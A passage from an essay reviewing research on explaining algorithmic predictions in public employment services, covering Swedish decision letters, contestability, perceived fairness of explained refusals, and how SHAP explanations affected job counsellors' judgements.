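Berman contrasts the letters with one from the Swedish Social Insurance Agency about sickness benefit. The agency explained that a person could receive half compensation only if their capacity for work had fallen by at least half. The recipient had worked 24 hours a week, more than half-time, for over three months since January, so they could receive no more than a quarter. The recipient could dispute the number of hours, or accept it and argue that working those hours did not show that their health had improved. They could also see that working half-time or less would have led to a different result.

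The sickness benefit decision applied a rule to a single fact, so it was easier to explain than a prediction based on 26 kinds of information. But the Danish tree also made a prediction, and it would have allowed a much more informative letter than the Swedish network did. The table compares what each explanation contained, using Berman's wording for the Danish one.

| | Swedish job programme | Sickness benefit | Danish tree |
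|---|---|---|---|
| Values used | No | Yes, such as 24 hours a week | Yes, such as "above 56" |
| Direction of each factor | No | Yes | Only if people can see the whole tree |
| Size of each factor's effect | No | Yes, the hours settled the matter | Only if people can see the whole tree |
| Threshold for the decision | No | Yes, half of normal capacity | No |

The Danish explanation gives a risk of 64 per cent but does not include what the office does with people at that level. Using an interpretable model does not fix this unless the letter also gives the threshold.

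Many of the faults in the Swedish letters had nothing to do with the neural network. The service could have printed each person's age and weeks of unemployment without understanding the network. Berman suggests that the letter explain that places depend on the service's current enrolment criteria, and leave out the list of factors because the ranking is unreliable. If the service also moved the length of unemployment into the statistical model, it could report a single score. A letter might then give the person's need for support as 4 on a scale from 0 to 10 and explain that the programme takes people between 3 and 7.

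Such a letter would be honest and would show people how close they were to a threshold, but it would not explain why their score was 4. Berman thinks the service would need an interpretable model to explain that, such as the linear regression it had already tested.

#### The service today

Berman's analysis covers only the first version of Prepare and Match. The service introduced a second version in April 2023, which is still running. Later that year the service, called Arbetsförmedlingen in Swedish, reported to the government on improvements to its statistical tool (Arbetsförmedlingen, 2023). *Ökad kostnadseffektivitet i matchningstjänsterna*, its report on the cost-effectiveness of programmes like Prepare and Match, describes changes planned for 2026, including the use of tax records to check whether participants have found work. It is unclear whether the letters now include people's values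 or the thresholds.

The service's explanations of other decisions remain poor. In *The Swedish Public Employment Service is criticised for shortcomings* (2025), the Parliamentary Ombudsman examined how the service removes people from its register of jobseekers. Officials had to choose one of eight preset reasons but could add text in a separate field. The Ombudsman thought this could make the stated reasons misleading or inaccurate, and noted that the problems had persisted despite several similar criticisms.

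In a later case before the Parliamentary Ombudsman, the service explained that a character limit led officials to send their reasons in a separate document, which the recipient could mistake for another decision. The service called such limits unacceptable. In another case before the Ombudsman, it admitted that it sometimes had two versions of the same decision. It planned to improve one of its case systems during 2026 and to move some types of decision to another system, but could not say when the practice would end. A person who wants to appeal has to know which text contains the real reasons. None of these problems came from a prediction, so replacing the neural network would not have solved them.

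### Evidence that a decision was wrong

Even a complete and faithful explanation may not show whether a decision was correct. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) examines what people could prove with three common explanation methods: counterfactual explanations, LIME and Anchors. Anchors looks for a few attribute values that are enough to produce the same decision in nearly all similar cases.

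They distinguish two ways a decision can be wrong. It is normatively wrong if it does not fit the person, for instance if the office sends the clerk on a course for the long-term unemployed when she would have found work within months. It is epistemically wrong if it does not fit the evidence, for instance if fewer than 35 per cent of people with her true attributes become long-term unemployed. A decision can fit the evidence but not the person, since some people at high risk find work anyway.

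Suppose the clerk is 56, and a counterfactual explanation shows that she would not have had to attend the course had she been 55. She objects that a year's difference in age should not matter. If she is right, the model has made a mistake, because both people should have received the same decision. But the mistake may be that the 55-year-old was not sent on the course too.

LIME helps people even less. Suppose it shows that more work experience raised the clerk's predicted risk, when common sense suggests that experience should lower it. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, such a conflict means that the model's probabilities are inaccurate for some files like hers. The inaccuracy may be too small to change anyone's decision. A conflict between common sense and an Anchors explanation can show that the model makes a wrong decision about someone similar to her, but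 not that it was wrong about her. These results assume that people's common sense is correct, which it often is not.

The clerk's table is faithful but has the same limitation, because a contribution that looks wrong may compensate for another that is too small. The table helps her contest the decision mainly because it includes a fact she knows to be false.

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that are relevant to the particular decision. The simplest is a wrong value in the person's file that changes the decision when corrected. They recommend that agencies show people their data and let them try a limited number of alternative values in the model. Their proof assumes that the model is otherwise correct, but an agency that denied this would cast doubt on its own decisions.

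Disagreement among equally good models is another kind of evidence. Suppose the office trains 20 such models, and 14 put the clerk above the threshold and six below it. Whichever side she belongs on, at least six of the models are wrong about her. So unless the office has a reason to prefer its own model, the chance that its decision is wrong is at least six in 20. Freiesleben and colleagues think that such disagreement can justify reversing a decision. A split of 14 to six seems a better reason to review the case than to reverse the decision, since most of the models support it.

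Huang and Grote make a useful distinction between evidence strong enough to start a review and evidence strong enough to overturn a decision. They think a person contesting a decision should need only the first kind. The office could check for disagreement without waiting for the clerk to complain, but it would have to train and maintain several models.

The remaining kind is evidence that the model did not consider, such as the clerk's job offer. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that decisions based on more evidence are on average at least as accurate, if the predictions make the best possible use of it. But an office's model can rarely take account of a fact that the office has never recorded. The jobseeker then has to convince an official that the fact matters, and the two negotiate.

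#### Checking the record

Huang and Grote are similarly pessimistic about counterfactual explanations. They imagine a bank that refuses a mortgage because it has recorded the applicant's debts incorrectly. An explanation that includes her debt-to-income ratio may alert her to the mistake, but one that includes only another attribute will not, and nobody knows in advance which one she needs. It would be easier for the bank to ask her whether its record was correct. Huang and Grote think this would guarantee that any error came to light, which seems optimistic for a file with 57 attributes, some of which a jobseeker may not understand or remember.

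Counterfactual explanations are more useful for detecting discrimination, but one is rarely enough. A model might reject an applicant who would have succeeded as a white man, even though changing only her race or only her gender would not have changed the decision. To rule out such cases, someone would have to test every combination of attributes. Three attributes have seven combinations, and ten have 1,023. Huang and Grote therefore propose that people should be able to ask the model several questions of their own, with help from a caseworker who knows the system and the law. The number of questions would have to be limited, because enough answers could reveal private information or allow someone to copy the model.

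Much of this does not require an interpretable model. An office with a neural network can show people their files, rerun the network with a corrected value and invite them to add facts. An interpretable model is clearly better when people want to contest a weight, because they can see what it is. It also lets them check whether a correction matters without relying on the office to run the software. But if explanations are meant to protect people from mistakes, that is at least as strong a reason for open records as for interpretable models.

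### What people ask for

Scott and colleagues held a workshop in Berlin in 2021 with 13 unemployed migrants, most of them refugees. The participants wanted to deal with a human being, receive genuine guidance and be seen as whole people. They did not object to profiling as long as the service used it to guide them and not to deny them support. The researchers had planned to discuss how to design algorithms, but concluded that no design would meet these needs unless employment services changed their role. The group was small and the researchers had chosen people at particular risk of discrimination, so other jobseekers might have different priorities.

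The participants' wish for guidance is closest to adapting, the use for which the clerk's table helps least. She cannot work out which jobs to apply for from a prediction that she has a 40 per cent risk of long-term unemployment. If she shares the participants' wish to be seen as a whole person, a list of attributes may do even less to satisfy it.

In *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) provide more direct evidence about explanations. They interviewed 24 people in Austria, 12 about the Austrian employment service's profiling tool and 12 about a health wristband for old people. The first group, made up of six current or former jobseekers and six counsellors, had half an hour to ask questions about the tool before voting on whether the service should adopt it. Five voted in favour, six against, and one did not vote.

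Participants wanted to know which attributes the tool used, why it used them and how much each one counted. They asked 28 questions of this kind, mostly before the researchers showed them a list of possible questions. This suggests that jobseekers and counsellors want the information that an interpretable model could provide. But they also asked questions that an individual explanation does not answer, including why the service wanted the tool, how it would affect conversations between counsellors and jobseekers, and what they could do about mistakes. One jobseeker asked whether there was a right of appeal.

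After receiving answers, most people did not feel that they understood the systems better. Across both groups, four participants rated their understanding higher and six rated it lower, while most reported no change. Lower ratings are not necessarily a bad sign, since people may have discovered how much they did not know. Nine participants became more confident in their vote. Some could not say what information they lacked, and one asked how the researcher would have voted. One jobseeker saw little point in understanding the system because they thought it served the agency's interests and not their own.

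These people were judging a proposal, however, and none had received a decision from the tool. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues came closer to a real dispute in *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (2025). They asked 21 people who had rented out their homes to imagine that a system proposed by the city of Amsterdam had flagged them for illegal holiday letting. Participants wanted help making sense of the decision, support in contesting it and a clear account of who was responsible. They were willing to talk to officials and outside advisers and wanted support from other people in the same position, so few of their wishes concerned the contents of a letter.

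A person may also want to contest the purpose of a system, which requires a different kind of explanation. *Two Means to an End Goal* (Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 14 experts about an algorithm that the French welfare agency uses to detect fraud. It distinguishes descriptive explanations of how a system works from normative explanations of whether its use is justified. It also distinguishes individual from collective challenges, and challenges in court from those outside it. The clerk's table is a descriptive explanation for an individual, so it would help her correct her own file. But a group of older jobseekers who objected to the use of age would need to know how the model treated all of them and what the office hoped to achieve.

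None of these studies tested whether explanations help people find mistakes, for instance by putting an error into someone's file and seeing whether they noticed it. Research on the easier question of whether people understand explanations has mixed results. *Information That Matters* cites an experiment in which interactive explanations and openly readable models improved lay people's comprehension, but a later study of interactive explanations found the opposite effect. In a study of a software-run financial adviser, SHAP explanations neither improved people's understanding nor helped them judge how far to trust the advice. Berman analysed the wording of the Swedish letters and recommends testing them on jobseekers.

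People may be better able to understand and contest a decision if somebody helps them. *Humans in the Contestability Loop* (2026) describes an interface designed with social counsellors to help them understand and contest a system for detecting welfare fraud. *Contestability on the Margins* recommends more money for the intermediaries who help people with applications and appeals. It also suggests that a system should ask for more information when a case is close to the threshold, which could prevent a wrong decision that someone would otherwise have to contest. The clerk's predicted risk was only five percentage points above the threshold. If the office had asked about her recent work then, it would have learned about the missing job before ordering her to attend the course.

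## Whether explained decisions seem fairer

Much of the research on explanations measures how fair people think a decision is after reading the reasons for it, which is a separate question from whether the decision is more just. Perceived fairness matters to agencies because Tyler and others found that people who think a procedure is fair are more willing to accept the result and cooperate with the authority. Hoeppner and Samek (2024) go further in *Procedural Fairness as Stepping Stone for Successful Implementation of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, claiming that people accept an algorithm's decision as legitimate only if they perceive it as fair.

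### Five versions of a refusal letter

Most of the evidence comes from vignettes, short invented cases that participants read and rate. *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024) used three cases from German public administration, in each of which the authority rejects a request. An asylum seeker asks to move from a reception centre in Cologne to one in Hamburg, where his sister lives. A mother applies for a place at a bilingual daycare centre near her home. A business psychology graduate applies for a master's degree in psychology.

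The 4,250 participants matched the German population aged 18 to 69 in age, gender and education. Each of them read all three refusals. The letters gave either no reasons or one of four kinds of reasons, and each participant saw the same version in all three cases. About half the participants read letters signed by an official called Meyer, and the others read unsigned letters with a notice that the decision was fully automated. After each case, participants rated from 1 to 7 how fair the decision was and how appropriately the authority had treated the applicant. The researchers averaged the two ratings.

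The table shows how much each kind of reason raised the average rating compared with a letter that gave none.

| Kind of reason | Example from the daycare case | Official's decision | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty reference | The office followed the "applicable regulations" | +0.39 | +0.30 |
| General rule | Places depend on the capacity of the chosen centres | +0.34 | +0.48 |
| Counterfactual | The mother could have had an offer if she had considered centres further away | +0.74 | +1.10 |
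| Causal | The centres she chose have no free places | +0.82 | +1.22 |

Counterfactual and causal reasons are individual because they apply the general rule to the applicant's own case. They raised ratings of automated decisions by more than a point and raised ratings of officials' decisions less, which narrowed the gap between the two. Participants rated automated decisions at least 0.47 points lower than officials' decisions with the other letters, but only about 0.2 points lower with individual reasons. In the asylum and university cases, this smaller difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

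An automated refusal with individual reasons scored about 3.8, and an official's refusal without reasons about 3.2. Participants therefore seem to have cared more about getting proper reasons than about who made the decision. Even so, 3.8 is slightly below the middle of the scale, so the reasons made the automated refusals seem less unfair but not fair.

Overall, participants rated counterfactual and causal reasons about equally. They rated the causal reason higher in the daycare case, perhaps because the counterfactual one only described how the mother could have got a place she did not want.

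### Empty reasons

An applicant learns nothing from a reference to the "applicable regulations", since public authorities always have to follow them. Yet such a reference raised ratings of automated decisions about a quarter as much as individual reasons did, and ratings of officials' decisions about half as much.

Henning and Langenbach relate this to a 1978 experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, in which someone asked to jump the queue for a photocopier because they had to make copies. When the request was small, people agreed about as often as when they heard a genuine reason. When it was larger, the empty reason worked no better than giving no reason. A refused daycare place matters more than a few minutes at a photocopier, so one might have expected an empty reason to fail in the German experiment too. It may have worked because participants were reading letters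 to other people and had nothing to lose.

The university case shows that a little information can be worse than none. When an official had signed the letter, participants rated the empty reference as highly as individual reasons, and more highly than the general rule. Henning and Langenbach suggest that the rule may have been too long. Another possible explanation is that the rule made the refusal look like a mistake. It set the limit for admission at a final grade of 2.10, and the applicant had 1.90, which is a better grade in Germany. The rule also required a relevant degree, but only the individual versions explained that hers included too few credits in biological psychology. An agency that publishes its rules and leaves people to apply them to their own cases may cause the same confusion.

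### Outcome and procedure

The experiment was supposed to measure both how fair the decision was and how fairly the authority had treated the applicant. The two ratings had a correlation of 0.88, so participants who thought the refusal was fair nearly always thought the authority had treated the applicant appropriately too. Causal reasons raised the rating of treatment by 1.09 points and the rating of the decision by 0.94. If reasons are part of a fair procedure, one would expect them to raise the rating of treatment more, as they did, but the difference is small.

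The reasons may have made participants feel that the authority had treated the applicant with respect, or simply convinced them that the refusal was right. Learning that a daycare centre has no free places could do both. Only the first effect would support the idea that explanations matter whatever the result, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

This also makes it hard to apply the results to the clerk. The German letters gave reasons that largely justified the refusal, but her table of contributions does not. Henning and Langenbach point out that their cases involved clear criteria that led directly to the result, and leave open how people would respond to decisions that rely on correlations. Their figures therefore don't show that a table like hers would raise perceived fairness by a point.

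### Open algorithms and explained decisions

Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, tested whether people's trust depends more on being able to see an algorithm or on having its decisions explained. The study used two vignettes, one about a refused visa, where officials have little discretion, and one about suspected welfare fraud, where they have a lot. Explaining the decision had a stronger effect on trust than making the algorithm accessible, and some of this trust extended to the human decision-maker. The effects differed between the two cases.

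Fang, Zhou and Chen (2025), in *A Replication of "Explaining Why the Computer Says No"*, repeated the study in China. Explanations again increased trust, but access to the algorithm also mattered, and transparency had a greater effect where officials had more discretion. If that is true elsewhere, an explanation may have a greater effect on the clerk, whose caseworker must use judgement, than on someone whose benefit depends on a fixed formula.

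Neither experiment is a reason to keep algorithms secret, since researchers can find faults in a published model whether or not publishing it increases trust. Trust also differs from perceived fairness, although the two are closely related. In *A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making* (2021), a small pilot study, people's ratings of how fair a procedure was had a correlation of 0.78 with their trust in the decision-maker. Those ratings had a correlation of only 0.23 with how well people understood the explanations, which was not statistically significant. A pilot cannot rule out a modest link, but the result suggests that people can think a procedure is fair without understanding it.

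### Kinds of explanation

An earlier study tested explanations more like the clerk's table. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, wrote vignettes in which a computer refused someone a loan or a promotion, raised the price of their car insurance, moved them off an overbooked flight or froze their bank account. They compared four kinds of explanation:

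- input influence, a list of contributions like the clerk's
- sensitivity, a kind of counterfactual explanation
- case-based, a similar case from the data the model had learned from
- demographic, how the system treated other people of the same age, gender and so on

The kind of explanation affected how fair decisions seemed mainly among participants who saw several kinds. They thought decisions with case-based explanations were less fair than others, especially those with sensitivity explanations. Among participants who saw only one kind, differences between the vignettes obscured any effect of the explanations. A jobseeker normally receives one letter and has nothing to compare it with, so choosing between these formats for their perceived fairness might make little difference to how fair an office's clients think its decisions are.

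The German experiment six years later fits this finding. Each participant saw one kind of reason, and ratings of counterfactual and causal reasons hardly differed overall. Ratings differed much more depending on whether the letter dealt with the applicant's own case.

*Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Starke, Baleis and colleagues, 2021) reviews 39 studies, 23 of them from the United States, and reports mixed results on explanations. Explaining news recommendations made them seem fairer. One study found that transparency increased perceived fairness, while another found no significant effect.

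In two studies, explanations exposed differences in how a system treated people. Min Kyung Lee and colleagues (2019) explained how an algorithm had divided something among a group. Participants thought the algorithm was fairer when the explanation helped them see that the division was equal, and less fair when it helped them see that the division was uneven. Jonathan Dodge and colleagues (2019) found that sensitivity and case-based explanations were better at exposing unfair differences between cases. Input influence and demographic explanations made participants more confident that they understood the model, and they rated it as fairer.

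Dodge's results suggest that the clerk's table might reassure her more than a counterfactual would, but be less useful for noticing that the office had treated her differently from someone else. If the office chose the highest-rated format, it could end up with the one that revealed least about unfairness.

### Other things that affect perceived fairness

Explanations are only one influence on perceived fairness. Szafran and Bach (2024), in *The Human Must Remain the Central Focus*, analysed 3,697 written answers in which members of a German panel explained why they thought automated decisions in various vignettes were fair or unfair. They grouped the answers under four themes: the human side of decisions, shortcomings of the data, the social impact of artificial intelligence and the properties of the technology. An individual explanation could reassure someone that the data about them were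 correct, but it would not satisfy someone who thought that only a human should decide.

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, studied why people think human judges are fairer than artificial ones. They found that the gap came mostly from beliefs about how accurate and thorough the judges were. Both a hearing and an interpretable decision narrowed it. An explanation may therefore make a decision seem fairer by giving the impression that someone has examined the case carefully. In the clerk's case that impression would be wrong, because nobody noticed the missing job.

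People may also prefer accuracy to explanations when they have to choose. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (2021) reports on two citizens' juries that discussed this choice in several settings. In recruitment and health care, including the allocation of kidneys, jurors thought more accurate systems were fairer than more explainable ones, partly because accurate systems would give people equal access to treatment. In criminal justice they thought explainable systems were fairer, and they doubted that a system should decide without human involvement. Employment offices fall somewhere between these settings, because offering a voluntary course resembles allocating a scarce treatment, while ordering someone to attend one is more like a court's order. The jurors' views show that people don't always see the more explainable system as fairer, though this doesn't settle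 what an office should do.

### Fewer appeals

An explanation may also affect whether people challenge a decision. A November 2026 press release, ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, describes an experiment by researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin. They asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had used AI and ruled against them. One group read how the AI worked, another read how it had reached its recommendation, and a third received no explanation.

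Explanations increased participants' confidence that the process was reliable from 2.82 to 4.22 on a seven-point scale, and their emotional trust in it from 2.72 to 3.60. Their intention to appeal fell from 5.26 without an explanation to 4.46 when they were told how the AI worked and 4.33 when they were told how it had reached its recommendation. With either explanation, participants were still more inclined to appeal than not.

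The researchers think explanations increased trust because they made the process seem fairer. Feeling respected accounted for 61 to 72 per cent of the relationship between explanations and trust. This is an estimate based on what participants reported, because the experiment varied the explanation but not how respected participants felt. Still, it fits the view that an explanation expresses respect for the person who receives it, and Räz's claim depends on that view.

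Courts might welcome fewer appeals, because appeals cost money and delay other cases. Whether fewer appeals are good for the people concerned depends on which appeals disappear. Suppose an employment office orders 1,000 people to attend a course, 100 of them because of mistakes in their files. Without explanations, 30 per cent of those 100 people appeal, and so do 30 per cent of the other 900. The office therefore receives 300 appeals, 30 of them from people whose files contain mistakes.

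The office then starts explaining its decisions, and the number of appeals falls to 200. The explanations might reassure everyone equally, in which case only 20 of the 100 people with mistakes in their files appeal, fewer than before. But the explanations might also help people spot mistakes, so that 80 of the 100 appeal, along with 120 of the other 900. The total would be the same in both cases, and the average intention to appeal in a survey might be too.

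An office that counted only its appeals could not tell these situations apart. The Dublin experiment, as the press release describes it, does not separate them either, because participants read about a ruling that went against them, not one that was wrong. A better test would give some people a mistaken decision and others a correct one, and see whether explanations made the first group more likely to appeal and the second less likely. A faithful explanation should have this effect, while a false one might make both groups less likely to appeal.

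Other research also links perceived fairness with less willingness to object. According to Starke and colleagues, students who thought a university's algorithmic admissions were fair were less inclined to protest against them, and people who felt that an employer's hiring system had treated them unfairly were more likely to consider legal action. These studies measured what people said they would do, which is a rough guide to what they would do in a real appeal, with its deadlines, costs and anxiety. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of evaluations in the UK justice system, found no study of the effects on people whose real cases had gone through an AI-assisted process.

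### The danger of contentment

The worry that fair treatment can make people content with bad results is older than the research on algorithms. In a 2005 research review, the psychologist Robert MacCoun called procedural fairness a double-edged sword. People's concern for fair procedures helps them accept decisions that go against them, which any legal system needs. But an authority can exploit this by offering a polite hearing instead of a better result. People with little power are most at risk, because authorities can satisfy them without giving up anything of value.

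Binns and colleagues raise a similar problem about explanations. They suggest that a format that made decisions seem fairer by exploiting people's biases would deserve the criticism often made of "nudges", which steer people's choices without their full awareness. They wanted to measure people's reactions, so they set aside whether their explanations described a model faithfully, but they acknowledge that explanations need to be more than comforting stories. Starke and colleagues mention a finding by A. J. Wang that makes the danger seem real. Participants were more willing to accept discriminatory results when they believed an algorithm, rather than a human, had produced them.

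Tyler's research supports a more favourable view of perceived fairness. Every authority has to disappoint some people and needs their cooperation afterwards. If they cooperate because they think it treated them fairly, it does not have to rely on threats or rewards. An employment office with 1,000 places for 1,200 deserving jobseekers will disappoint 200 of them however well it decides. It is better for everyone if those 200 can see that the office took them seriously and do not give up on it.

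The people Tyler interviewed judged the police and courts on the quality of their decisions and the correction of mistakes as well as on courtesy, so courtesy alone would not have earned high ratings.

An authority's attempt to seem fair can also backfire if it only pretends to listen. In experiments from the 1970s, the psychologist Robert Folger and colleagues found that people who had been able to state their views were sometimes more dissatisfied with a bad result than people who had not, especially if they learned that others also thought the result was unfair. Folger called this the frustration effect.

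This protection depends on people finding out, which is less likely with an explanation than with a hearing. In a conversation, the clerk can see when her caseworker is looking at the screen and not listening. If the office sends her a list of contributions from an unreliable method such as LIME, it will look just like a faithful one. She might feel respected, decide not to appeal and never learn that the explanation was wrong. Tyler's defence of perceived fairness therefore applies better to face-to-face treatment than to after-the-fact explanations of a black box, for which MacCoun's warning is more apt.

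Tyler's findings show that an authority benefits from seeming fair, and MacCoun objects that it benefits whether or not it is fair. Both would favour an office that explains its decisions truthfully and corrects its mistakes, and such an office would probably have better ratings than one that did neither. They disagree about how reassuring high ratings are. An office that sets its own targets, writes its own letters and measures its own clients' satisfaction has an incentive to aim for good ratings and go no further, which is a good reason to side with MacCoun that high ratings don't prove an office is fair.

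### Ratings as evidence of justice

Perceived fairness still has some value as evidence. If explanations matter because they show respect, it matters whether the people who receive them feel respected. An office might send faithful tables of contributions and find that most jobseekers feel reduced to a list of numbers. The tables might still give people something that justice requires, but the office would have failed to communicate respect and would have good reason to change how it presented them. Ratings can also reveal objections that staff had not thought of, especially if the office asks people to explain their answers, as Szafran and Bach did.

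High ratings are weaker evidence than low ones. A low rating may only reflect dislike of the result, but it gives the office something to investigate. The German experiment shows that an empty sentence about regulations can produce a high rating. A high rating also doesn't show whether the explanation was faithful, and someone reading about another person's case cannot notice that a job is missing from the file.

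Average ratings are also weak evidence of equal treatment, because people cannot judge it from their own letters. Participants in Lee's study could judge the division because they saw how it affected the whole group.

Fairness ratings would be better evidence if researchers tested whether they fall when something is wrong. An experiment could give some participants a false explanation and others a faithful one, or insert a mistake in some participants' files that a careful reader could spot. If ratings stayed equally high, they would be measuring reassurance. Lee's results are encouraging because people became more critical when an explanation revealed something they thought was unfair.

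## What caseworkers gain from explained predictions

Most jobseekers hear about a prediction from a caseworker, who may also have the power to change it. An explanation on the caseworker's screen can therefore matter to the clerk even if she never sees it. Her caseworker could use it to tell her why she has to attend the course, notice the missing job, find her something more useful, or decide that the prediction is wrong. European law also relies on officials to oversee such systems. The Irish research institute NERI (2026) points out that the "human" in the European Union's rules on human oversight is largely the institution or professional using the system, not the citizen.

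### Giving the client reasons

Since 2020, Estonia's unemployment insurance fund has used OTT, a random forest that predicts how likely a person is to find work within 180 days and lists the attributes that influenced the prediction. *Explaining It Your Way* (Weitz, Schlagowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a one-day workshop with five consultants who use the tool, all from one department.

The consultants trusted the tool, partly because its predictions usually agreed with their own, but they rarely mentioned its results to clients. They worried that relying on it would damage their clients' trust in them. One said that being unable to explain a prediction "won't make a good impression on my client".

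The caseworkers already had a list of influential attributes, but they also wanted to know why those attributes mattered and how clients could improve their chances. They asked for explanations in words because they already had plenty of charts and could copy text into a client's action plan.

Two of the explanations they drafted concern a client in the countryside without a driving licence. One is that people without a licence are statistically less likely to find work in rural areas. The other is that the client can reach fewer workplaces. An interpretable model can supply the first explanation, which is a pattern in the data, but the consultant has to know the second, which is a cause, from elsewhere.

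Five specialists in child protection had similar wishes, though so few people cannot represent the profession. MIT LIDS's *Making machine learning more useful to high-stakes decision makers* reports that even a simple model confused them if its attributes were described in unclear language. They were less interested in how the model worked than in why its prediction differed from their intuition. Showing how much each attribute contributed to the prediction can help with this, because a specialist can see which attribute counted for more or less than she expected, though it does not settle whether she or the model is right.

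Explanations can also help people who advise citizens from outside the agency. *Humans in the Contestability Loop* found that explanations could give social counsellors possible grounds for a challenge and make it easier for them to talk to clients. It also reports that the counsellors remained crucial, partly because they considered how information would affect the client emotionally.

### Spotting mistakes

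A caseworker can ask the client whether the file is right. *Prediction versus Discretion* (Rambjer, 2025) reports that caseworkers in Sweden could correct the information during the first meeting and run the tool again. But they saw only the recommended category, not the score behind it, so they could not tell from the screen which entries were worth checking. With a table like the clerk's, a caseworker would see "no job recorded in the past year" and could ask about it.

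Such checks matter because official records are often incomplete. When the Swedish service examined a sample of files by hand, 20 to 25 per cent contained a note that the person had found work or begun full-time study, information missing from the register on which the service had trained its model.

An explanation can also hide a mistake. If the record wrongly shows a year without work, a caseworker who doesn't know the clerk's history may see that year as a good reason for a high prediction, so the error makes the prediction more convincing. This is a form of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output without checking it properly. In laboratory experiments, people who could see how a simple model worked were less able to notice and correct its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

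Officials may follow a prediction when it fits what they already believe and reject it when it does not, which researchers call selective adherence. This is harmful if the official's beliefs are a poor guide to when the model is wrong. Suppose that 70 of every 100 high-risk predictions are right. A caseworker who overrules ten of them at random will on average correct three mistakes and make seven new ones. She improves on the model only if more than half of the predictions she overrules are wrong.

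### An experiment with job counsellors

A field experiment tested whether explanations help counsellors do this. It ran from October 2019 to June 2020 in the employment service of a European Union country. The researchers do not name the country, but the counsellors' screens were in Portuguese. An XGBoost model estimated each new client's risk of being out of work for a year or more and rated it low, medium or high.

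In three job centres, 77 counsellors saw the rating and the score. In three others, 79 counsellors also saw the six attributes that SHAP ranked as most important. For high ratings, these were the six that had raised the risk most. Counsellors kept the rating or replaced it with their own, then stated their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers collected the clients' actual outcomes in December 2021.

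Zejnilović, Lavado and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning Informed Decision-Making with Interpreted Model's Outputs*, found that the explanations made counsellors slightly more confident but had a negligible effect on the quality of their decisions. Wan, Belo and colleagues (2024), in *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It*, then looked separately at 5,728 cases that the model had rated high. They found that explanations lowered the accuracy of the counsellors' final ratings by about 3.5 percentage points when the explanations did not mention a university degree, and by about 14 points when they did.

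The degree mattered because counsellors tended to lower the rating of clients with degrees, whereas the model associated a degree with a higher risk. Most of the additional loss came from cases in which counsellors changed the rating. In cases involving degrees, changed ratings were less likely to be right than ratings the counsellors had kept, by about 16 points without explanations and about 27 points with them. Wan and colleagues think the explanation focused the counsellors' attention on the point of disagreement and away from everything else about the client.

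Explanations that matched the counsellors' own views could also be harmful. *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (Wan, Belo and Zejnilović, 2022), an earlier analysis of the same experiment, identified the attributes that most influenced the counsellors' own ratings, such as age and receipt of a social integration subsidy. Explanations containing at least four of these attributes raised the counsellors' confidence by 0.28 points compared with explanations containing none. The counsellors had learned little they did not already believe, so they had little reason to be more confident.

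The counsellors who kept a high rating also became about 0.17 points more confident when the explanation mentioned a degree, although they were right no more often. The experiment therefore offers some evidence that explanations can make officials more comfortable with a prediction without making them better at judging it, and stronger evidence of selective adherence.

These results call for caution because the researchers assigned whole job centres to the two groups, so differences between the six centres could account for some of the results. Wan and colleagues argue that this does not explain the results on confidence, because the effect grew as the explanations matched the counsellors' beliefs more closely. The follow-up also coincided with the pandemic, when the labour market was unusual. The counsellors' view of degrees might have led to better judgements in another year, and Wan and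 colleagues accept that such disagreement can sometimes improve decisions.

SHAP explains predictions after the fact, but an interpretable model would not necessarily have prevented the harm. The counsellors went wrong when they disagreed with the model, and a faithful explanation would also have mentioned the degree if the model relied on it. They might have done better if someone had explained why graduates in that service were at higher risk. They also never learned which of their earlier ratings had turned out to be right, which the service could have told them without explaining any predictions.

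Evidence from other fields is also discouraging. Chen and Talwalkar (2023), in *Are model explanations useful in practice?*, report that explanations of black-box models did not help people detect fraud or match papers with reviewers. Explanations seem more useful to caseworkers for talking to clients and checking facts than for judging whether a prediction is right, though nobody has tested their use for checking facts in an employment office.

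### Choosing suitable help

Räz suggests that caseworkers could use an individual explanation to develop a personal strategy for a client. He gives a fictitious example based on his model's income curve. Risk rises with income above 6,000 francs, so a caseworker might advise a client who earned more than that to lower her wage expectations. The same advice might be wrong for someone who earned 5,000 francs, because risk falls as income rises at that level. Räz notes that the example assumes previous income is closely related to the wage a person now expects.

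The advice also requires the stronger assumption that lowering a person's expectations would lower her risk. The curve compares different people, so it does not show what happens when one person lowers her expectations. Well-paid people may be out of work for longer because they refuse lower wages, in which case the advice could help. But it may also be because few employers need someone so senior, or because hiring for such posts takes months. An employer might even distrust a former manager who applied for a junior job.

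Following the advice would not change the model's prediction, because a person's previous insured income stays the same whatever pay she now asks for. If the advice did work, she might earn less for years, and a model that predicts only long-term unemployment would not measure that loss.

Such mistakes are easy to make because an explanation of a model can look like an explanation of the world. Wan and colleagues give the example of an explanation showing that being over 56 raised a client's rating. This is true of the model, but a counsellor can easily take it to mean that age itself keeps the client out of work. Case managers in Estonia could make this mistake, since they already use OTT when deciding whether a client needs a language course or driving lessons.

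#### Risk and benefit

Even the correct causes of a person's risk would not show how much a particular course would help. Rambjer distinguishes giving help to those most at risk from giving it to those who would gain most, and combines the two aims in a formula:

value of a place = α × risk + (1 − α) × gain

Here risk is the probability that the person will not find work without the programme, gain is how much the programme raises her probability of finding work, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how much policymakers care about need.

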